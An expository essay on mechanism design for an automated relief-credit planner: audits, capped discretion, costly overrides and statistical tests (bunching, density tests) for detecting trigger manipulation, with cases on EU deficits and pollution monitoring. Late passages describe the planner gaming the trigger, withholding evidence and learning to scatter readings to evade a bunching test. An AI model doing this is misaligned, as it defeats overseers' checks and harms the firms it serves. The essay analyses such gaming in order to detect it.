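Duncan and Nolan model a risk-averse entrepreneur who borrows from a lender. If audits are always accurate, the best contract usually combines random audits with large penalties and rewards for telling the truth. If audits sometimes contradict a truthful report, the entrepreneur worries more about losing such a dispute than about the cost of extra audits. The best contract then has smaller penalties and always audits the worst reports, but no others. It also involves less borrowing, because errors make large loans expensive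 to enforce.

For relief credit, this favours auditing every use of the override with a modest fine over auditing a few with a ruinous one. The case is strongest when a bad season has left firms with few reserves. If audits are very inaccurate, they may not be worthwhile. Halac and Yared observe that such an audit amounts to "money burning", because people bear the cost and no one learns much.

### Capping the board's discretion

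The board itself may use a genuine trigger as an excuse to give too much. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2004) study this problem for a central bank that knows something about the economy that the public does not. The bank could use its knowledge to adjust policy, but it is also tempted to claim repeatedly that conditions justify a stimulus. Athey and colleagues prove that, under a fairly general condition on how likely different states of the economy are, the best rule is a cap on inflation. The bank may choose any rate up to the cap, whatever it claimed or did in the past.

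The cap should be tighter when the board is more strongly tempted to give too much relief. Suppose the right amount of relief is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the board knows the right amount but always wants to give somewhat more. A legislature that wants to minimize the average squared error sets the cap equal to the average right amount in the seasons when the cap binds.

| How much extra the board wants to give | Best cap | Seasons in which the cap binds |
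|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 4 | 6 | 80% |
| 5 or more | 5 | 100% |

In the last row, the board has no discretion and always gives 5. When the board wants to give 2 extra, a cap of 8 reduces the average squared error from 4 to 2.9, while a fixed payment of 5 raises it to 8.3. A cap also reduces what firms can gain by manufacturing a trigger.

The cap's drawback is that a region that really needs 10 gets only 8. The legislature could let the board exceed the cap if an auditor confirms the need. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) shows that this arrangement, a threshold with an escape clause, is the best possible if verification is cheap enough. Trade agreements work in much the same way. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how governments may set any tariff below an agreed cap but must verify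 their circumstances before exceeding it.

If an audit costs 1 in the same units as the squared error, it is worth having when the right amount is above 9, because a cap of 8 would then produce a squared error of more than 1. Once auditors deal with those seasons, the cap has to suit only the others, and the best cap falls to 7. Audits therefore allow a tighter limit on the board even in seasons when nobody carries one out. Halac and Yared show that, however cheap audits are, the principal (here the legislature) always does better by letting the least needy cases through at a low level without checking than by auditing every case.

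But the board will ask for audits too often. With a cap of 7, it prefers an audit whenever the right amount is above 7, even though at 7.5 the audit corrects an error of only 0.5. The legislature could threaten to refuse extra relief if the audit finds a need below 9. Carrying out that threat would mean giving a region less than the auditor had just confirmed it needed, and Halac and Yared doubt that real principals can do this. Their alternative is to make the agent bear some of the audit's cost, for example by having the board pay part of it from its own budget.

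If audits are expensive, the best rule can be to require an audit only for medium amounts and allow the largest without one. This saves on audits and still stops people with small needs from claiming medium ones. But it works only if the legislature can commit to decisions it will later regret, including overpaying some regions that it has audited. Otherwise, the threshold with an escape clause is the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile.

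### Making overrides costly to use

Someone who gives up nothing by invoking an escape clause will invoke it all the time. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, prove this for governments that agree on a low tariff cap for normal times and a higher one for times of exceptional political pressure. Only the government knows how much pressure it faces, so it can always claim that the pressure is exceptional. The lower cap then has no effect, and the escape clause is useless. Bagwell and Staiger examine three ways to make a government give something up when it invokes the clause.

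The first is to require a government that uses the clause to charge exactly the higher tariff, even if it would prefer something in between. Only a government under heavy pressure will find this worthwhile. A relief board could similarly attach a condition that hurts healthy firms more than failing ones. If relief came with a two-year ban on dividends, which cost healthy firms 6 but failing firms almost nothing, the gain from a manufactured trigger would fall from 8 to 2. This has the same effect on healthy firms as the fine of 24, without the board having to detect anything.

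The second approach is to have the government pay the trading partners it harms, and pay more for higher tariffs. In Bagwell and Staiger's model, sufficiently patient governments can then reach the best possible tariffs. The payment itself wastes nothing, because the trading partners receive all of it.

The third is a waiting period. Under the safeguards agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government that has protected an industry must wait as long as that protection lasted before protecting it again. Bagwell and Staiger find that such a rule can raise welfare, at least if governments are patient, the extra tariff is small and all levels of political pressure are about equally likely.

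A waiting period would help relief credit only a little. If the board may not override in the season after an override, patient firms that set off the trigger give up their chance of relief the following season. That chance is worth about 1.9 to them, so the range falls only from 4 to about 3.5. The region also has no override in about 27% of seasons, which leaves the planner's real errors uncorrected. On balance, the average rises from 6 to 6.2.

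Bagwell and Staiger's result differs from Athey and colleagues' finding that past behaviour should not matter, probably partly because different parties bear the punishment. A country that loses the right to raise tariffs suffers while its trading partners benefit, but when a central bank loses flexibility, the public it serves is harmed too. A relief board is closer to the central bank, because firms with real losses bear the punishment for its earlier overrides.

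The person who overrides can also face a penalty, like the loss Lohmann's government suffers when it dismisses its central banker. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure*, show how such a penalty can arise without anyone imposing it. In their model, a central bank under political pressure promises to keep inflation below a cap. If it breaks the cap, people expect high inflation, and a period of high inflation follows before the cap returns. The threat of that period keeps the bank to its promise most of the time. The best rule lets the bank break the cap after extreme pressure only if such pressure is rare.

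Burdens of this kind deter good overrides as well as bad ones. Suppose an override would prevent 10 units of harm, but board members give that harm only a fifth of its full weight, and the criticism and paperwork from overriding are as bad for them as 3 units. They will leave the error alone, because preventing it is worth only 2 to them. A fairer design would compensate them for the burden if a later review confirms that the planner was wrong.

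Germany's fiscal rule discourages overrides in a more useful way. Until 2010, the government could exceed its deficit limit during a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could mean almost anything. The clause now covers only natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and have a major impact on its finances. Parliament has to approve both its use and a plan for paying back the excess. The repayment plan discourages the government from using the clause, and does so without wasting money. Requiring parliament's approval takes the decision away from the government that wants to spend.

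### Who pulls the trigger

A machine can suspend the rule the moment the index reaches 16, which matters in a fast-moving panic. But it responds only to the index reading, so it will also suspend the rule when someone has deliberately pushed the index to 16.

An official with an interest in the outcome may know the cause and ignore it. A minister who faces an election in the region will rarely refuse relief, and a manager who bought the planner may not want to admit that it has failed. Athey and colleagues argue that if a central bank knows nothing about the economy that society doesn't, society can work out the best policy equally well and gains nothing by giving the bank discretion. Likewise, an official who sees only the index can add only his own bias to the decision, so the board may as well leave it to the machine. For a decision-maker without special knowledge, Athey and colleagues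 suggest a simple rule that he may break if he explains why.

An independent body with access to bank records can do better than either. Suppose it refuses half of the manufactured triggers, but also one genuine case in ten. Firms then expect to gain only 4 from a manufactured trigger, and the range falls to 2.8. The region averages 7.1 a season, compared with 6 under the machine. If firms suffer part of the harm before relief arrives, the body's advantage shrinks, but it still does better than the machine unless more than about 6 of the 10 units of harm occur first. A relief board, which has weeks to decide, can probably meet that standard.

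Bagwell and Staiger suggest that the WTO, which has a stronger dispute system than its predecessor, may be relying on investigation to establish whether a government's circumstances justify protection. The older agreement relied more on making protection costly. They leave open whether relying on investigation is practical.

A designer can also split the decision into two steps. The machine would pause the planner as soon as the index reached 16, and an independent body would then check the cause before deciding whether anyone deserved compensation. Firms would gain little from the pause itself, and a false alarm would delay the region's loans by a few weeks. The board would still have to settle accounts after each pause, or firms would learn to use pauses to put off a rate increase.

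Independence is hard to maintain, even when it is written into law. Halac and Yared cite Binder (2018), which found that 10% of central banks face political pressure on average, and that such pressure is associated with higher and more persistent inflation. A body that hands out relief would probably face more pressure than a central bank, because the firms that want its money know which decision they need. The body also needs its own access to the banks' records, because a planner that favors the override may not pass on evidence of manipulation.

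## Testing whether a trigger is being gamed

A body with its own access to the data can look for gaming in the readings without waiting for a whistleblower. Readings that firms manipulate should pile up at the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching, and leave a gap below it. Methods for measuring bunching come from tax research, and Kleven (2016) reports in *Bunching* that they spread as administrative data became easier to obtain.

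### Measuring the excess

Suppose the relief-credit scheme covers 20 regions and has run for ten seasons, which gives 200 readings. If the true state is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 and nobody manipulates the index, about 10 readings should fall in each unit of the index. Firms with a manipulation range of 4 move every reading between 12 and 16 up to the threshold of 16. That leaves no readings between 12 and 16, and about 50 between 16 and 17.

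An analyst who sees only the readings has to estimate what they would have looked like without manipulation. She counts them in bins one unit wide and sets aside the bins near the threshold, here those from 12 to 17. She then fits a smooth curve to the other bins and extends it across the part she set aside. The 120 readings below 12 and the 30 above 17 both work out at 10 per unit, so her curve is flat. Finally, she compares the curve with the actual counts:

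excess between 16 and 17 = 50 − 10 = 40

missing between 12 and 16 = 40 − 0 = 40.

Chance would typically move a count of 10 by about 3, so it can't explain a count of 50. The excess also equals the missing mass, as it should if every extra reading came from just below the threshold. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) uses this kind of balance to work out the width of the interval that the bunched observations came from. Here, 40 extra readings at 10 per unit must have come from an interval of 4 units, which is the manipulation range. Because the range is √(2B/c), B/c is 8. If the analyst knows that relief is worth 8, she can conclude that c is 1 without paying anyone to manipulate the index.

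Real gaps have unclear edges because some firms don't manipulate, so the estimate depends heavily on the curve. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) points out that the data cannot show the shape of the original distribution in the interval that people have left. A comparison group, such as similar regions with no relief scheme, can help to estimate that shape.

The ramp from 12 to 20 described earlier reduces gaming, but it also makes the remaining gaming harder to detect. Most firms raise the index by 1 point under the ramp, which leaves only about 10 readings missing around 12 and 10 extra at 20.

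### The density test

A density test asks only whether readings are more common just above the threshold than just below it, so it doesn't need a curve across the gap. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, set out the standard version:

1. Sort the n readings into narrow bins, none of which includes values from both sides of the threshold.
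2. Fit a straight line to the bin heights on each side separately. Give the nearest bins the most weight and ignore any that are further away than a chosen distance h.
3. Extend both lines to the threshold. Their heights there, f₊ above and f₋ below, are the estimated shares of all readings per unit of the index.
4. Calculate θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋ and divide it by its standard error, which is approximately √[(24/5)(1/f₊ + 1/f₋)/(nh)].

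If the result is above 2 or below −2, chance is an unlikely explanation for the jump.

Suppose that only some firms manipulate the index, and that the lines meet the threshold at 15 readings per unit from above and 7.5 from below. With 200 readings and h = 2, θ and its standard error are both 0.69. Readings are twice as common just above the threshold as just below it, but the analyst would need about 800 readings to rule out chance.

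McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote. In contested elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990, the distribution of Democratic candidates' margins showed no clear jump at zero, as expected when thousands of voters can't coordinate. In votes by House members from 1857 to 2004, there was strong evidence of a jump at the point where a bill passes. Members can trade votes because they vote publicly and deal with each other repeatedly.

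Researchers often treat a statistically insignificant result as proof that nobody manipulated anything. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, calls this a fallacy, because a small sample can hide a large jump. He re-examined 45 thresholds from 36 publications, and in over 44% of cases the data could not rule out a jump of 50%. He recommends deciding beforehand how large a jump would matter and then testing whether the true jump is smaller. In the example above, his method gives a ratio of anywhere from 0.6 to 6.3, so the board still cannot tell whether there was no jump or a large one.

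### When firms and the planner both move the readings

A planner that avoids the trigger produces an excess of readings just below the threshold. If it can control the index precisely and holds every reading that would have been above 16 just under 16, there are 50 readings between 15 and 16 and none above. The last column of the table shows the result if firms manipulate the index in half of the regions and the planner avoids the trigger in the other half.

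| Reading | Nobody interferes | Firms manipulate | Planner avoids the trigger | Half the regions each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 12 to 15 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| 15 to 16 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 16 to 17 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 17 to 20 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 15 |

In the mixed case, 25 readings lie just below the threshold and 25 just above it, so a density test finds no jump. An analyst who suspects only the firms will also find 40 readings between 12 and 16, as many as she would expect without gaming. She can still detect the gaming by looking at both sides together, because 50 readings lie between 15 and 17 instead of the expected 20, and there are too few on either side of that range.

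McCrary warns that his test may not be informative unless everyone moves the measure in the same direction. In his example, teachers fail some pupils who would benefit from summer school and pass an equal number who would be harmed by it, and the test detects nothing because the changes cancel out. This can also happen when a trigger combines several scores, because readings may pile up above one part of the boundary and below another. *Global Testing in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) deals with this by accounting for the direction of the jump at each part of the boundary before adding the jumps together.

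The board can avoid much of the problem by testing regions where firms are well organised separately from regions where they are not. It should also look further below the threshold for signs of gaming by the planner. The planner that stopped at 14 to allow for random events would leave no spike at the threshold, because its readings would be spread between 12 and 16.

### Government deficits near the 3% limit

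European Union countries have faced a government deficit limit of 3% of GDP since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, tested whether deficits bunch around this limit, using data on EU members and candidates from 1970 to 2017. Because they had only 1,152 observations, each covering one country in one year, they estimated the expected distribution from observations without the rule instead of fitting a curve to the data, the usual method. They gave more weight to observations that resembled countries about to adopt the rule. An observation with an estimated 80% chance of adoption has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one with a 20% chance has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

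Under the rule, the share of observations between a deficit of 4.3% and a surplus of 3.3% was 19 percentage points higher than expected, with a standard error of 8 points. About 86% of the excess came from larger deficits and 14% from larger surpluses, though the contribution from surpluses could easily be due to chance. On average, government balances improved by about 1.5% of GDP.

This is reasonable evidence that the limit changed what governments did, but not that they stopped just short of it. The band is almost eight points wide and includes countries that broke the rule. When Caselli and Wingender left out the 1970s and 1980s, their preferred model gave a band from a deficit of 2.55% to a surplus of 7.48%, which doesn't contain the limit, and the evidence for an excess was weaker. Many countries also adopted the rule when they joined the EU.

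Caselli and Wingender did not investigate how governments reduced their deficits. The same bunching could result from governments cutting spending or raising taxes, as the rule's designers wanted, or from governments gaming the rule by moving spending off the books.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The evidence on American air pollution is stronger because it doesn't depend on estimating an unseen distribution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below national limits. Many sites have measured particles only every sixth day because daily monitoring costs about twice as much. The EPA publishes the monitoring dates a year ahead.

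Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to track particle pollution on the other five days, when the monitors were off. His data cover 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

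Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so few other explanations are plausible. Zou also found no gap where nobody had a reason to game the schedule, either around sites that measured every day or around more than 800 monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. When the EPA's six-day monitors were retired, the gap around them closed because pollution rose on the days when they would have been running. This suggests that polluters had held back on monitored days instead of shifting their pollution to other days.

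Local governments seem to have played a part. Many warn residents on days of bad air to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 such warnings and found that cities were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Counties face the penalties for breaking the limits, so they have a motive similar to the planner's.

The satellite passes over once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measures the whole column of air rather than the air people breathe. Its data can't show which factory or city held back. Even so, this is much better evidence of gaming than the deficit study, because the improvement appeared only on days that counted.

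### Checks that do not rely on bunching

Zou's study combines two checks that a relief board could also use, an independent measure and timing. The independent measure should reflect firms' distress but not affect their relief, as electricity use or tax receipts might. In the 200-reading example, the 50 readings between 16 and 17 average 16.1, but the true states behind them average 14.5. If electricity use is an unbiased guide to the true state, with a typical error of 3 points, its average over those 50 readings will be accurate to about 0.4 points. The board could then clearly detect the 1.6-point gap across the group, although it could say little about any one region.

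In Colorado, rain gauges stayed dry under storm clouds, a discrepancy that can indicate a false reading. Comparing readings with other evidence works best against falsification, because staged distress can change the other evidence too, for example by reducing electricity use.

Monitors can also lose their independence over time. In Chinese cities, outside firms run the air-pollution monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* reports a clear drop in air pollution around the time a city signs other contracts with the firm that runs its monitors. This suggests that cities may be paying for better readings.

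The board can check whether late payments cluster in the week before it reads the index and clear soon afterwards. Firms that are genuinely short of money will usually take longer to recover. Gaps in the data can be suspicious too. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether American pollution monitors tended to shut down when local governments were forecasting bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with similar strategic behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. An ordinary 5% standard would flag about 65 of those monitors by chance, so they used statistical methods designed for large numbers of tests. A board that tests 20 regions separately at that standard should expect about one false alarm.

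A third check is to change the threshold. If the board raises it from 16 to 18, firms that manipulate readings should empty the range from 14 to 18 and leave 50 readings between 18 and 19. A planner that avoids the trigger should move its excess readings to just below 18, though it may take several seasons to learn the new limit. Any pile of readings that stays at 16 has another cause. Changing the threshold in only some regions would help separate the effect of the change from that of the weather.

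Comparing readings from before and after the scheme began can also reveal exposure, which bunching tests miss. If firms run down their reserves and this raises every true state by 2 points, the whole distribution shifts up without bunching at the threshold. With 200 readings from each period, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.6, so a 2-point shift would be easy to detect. The board would still have to rule out worse weather as the cause.

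### How a test can mislead

Readings can cluster without gaming. If late payments enter the index in whole numbers, many readings will be exactly 15, 16 or 17. *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016) warns that standard tests can perform poorly on such data and proposes comparing the count at the threshold with what a smooth pattern would imply. If the pattern is smooth, roughly a third of the readings at 15, 16 and 17 should be at 16. The board can also run its test at 8 or 12, where reaching the number brings no relief. A jump there would suggest a quirk of the index rather than gaming.

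Noise has the opposite effect and can hide real gaming. Suppose firms aim for exactly 16, but random errors move every reading by up to 2 points in either direction. There are then about 15 readings per unit both just below and just above 16, so a density test at the threshold finds nothing. There are still 60 readings between 14 and 18 instead of 40, but the excess per unit is only half as large as before and is easier to mistake for a natural hump.

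The shortage of data is more serious for relief credit than for taxes, where researchers may have millions of returns. A single region with one season a year would take 200 years to produce 200 readings. After ten seasons, the range from 12 to 16 would be empty about one time in nine even if nobody had interfered. After 20 seasons, that chance falls to about 1%, so complete and consistent manipulation would be visible, but occasional manipulation would not.

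A count of zero bunched observations is especially easy to misread. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) shows that a common method for calculating uncertainty then gives an interval of zero width, which looks like a precise estimate of zero even though the sample may just be too small. For very small samples, *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018) lists an alternative that treats readings close to the threshold like coin tosses. If five readings fall within one point of the threshold of 16, the chance that all five lie above it without manipulation is about 1 in 32.

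Firms that know about a test may also adapt to it. If a reading of 16.1 attracts an audit, they have a reason to push the index further. With a range of 4, firms that felt they had to reach 18 to avoid suspicion could do so only from a true state of 14 or more, so manufactured triggers would fall from 20% of seasons to 10%. A known test would deter some manipulation even while firms were evading it. The gap below the threshold is the more durable sign of gaming, because firms can spread out their excess readings but can't fill the gap without giving up relief.

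A planner could adapt to these tests more thoroughly. If its designers penalise it for bunching its readings, it may learn to scatter them below the threshold while still treating firms harshly. The board should therefore keep the test results out of the planner's objective. It might also keep secret which independent measures it uses, though the trigger itself can stay public.

### Acting on a positive result

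If the board finds an excess that moves with the threshold and is inconsistent with an independent measure, it has good reason to believe that someone is responding to the trigger. It can then justify audits, a different threshold or a ramp. The result also helps it choose what to audit. In the 200-reading example, half of all firings are manufactured, but the share rises to four in five for firings with readings between 16 and 17.

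The remaining one in five are genuine, so the pattern can't justify punishing any particular region. The board needs evidence about individual firms, such as bank records showing that they could have paid. A jump may also have an innocent cause. The jump McCrary found in House votes could arise because leaders call a vote only when they expect a bill to pass narrowly, without anyone changing a vote improperly.

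Bunching also doesn't reliably predict what would happen under a different trigger. Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf, in *Bunching at the Kink*, studied drug spending by elderly Americans, which bunches where their insurance becomes less generous. Several economic models fitted the bunching but gave very different predictions of how spending would respond to other insurance contracts. Likewise, a manipulation range of 4 in the relief-credit index fits both firms whose costs rise as m²/2 and firms that pay a flat 2 for every point. Under the ramp, the first kind would still raise the index by 1 point, while the second would stop manipulating it.

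An excess of readings just below the threshold doesn't prove that the planner is doing harm. The readings look the same whether the planner eased its terms or delayed its loans, so the board has to check when the loans arrived.
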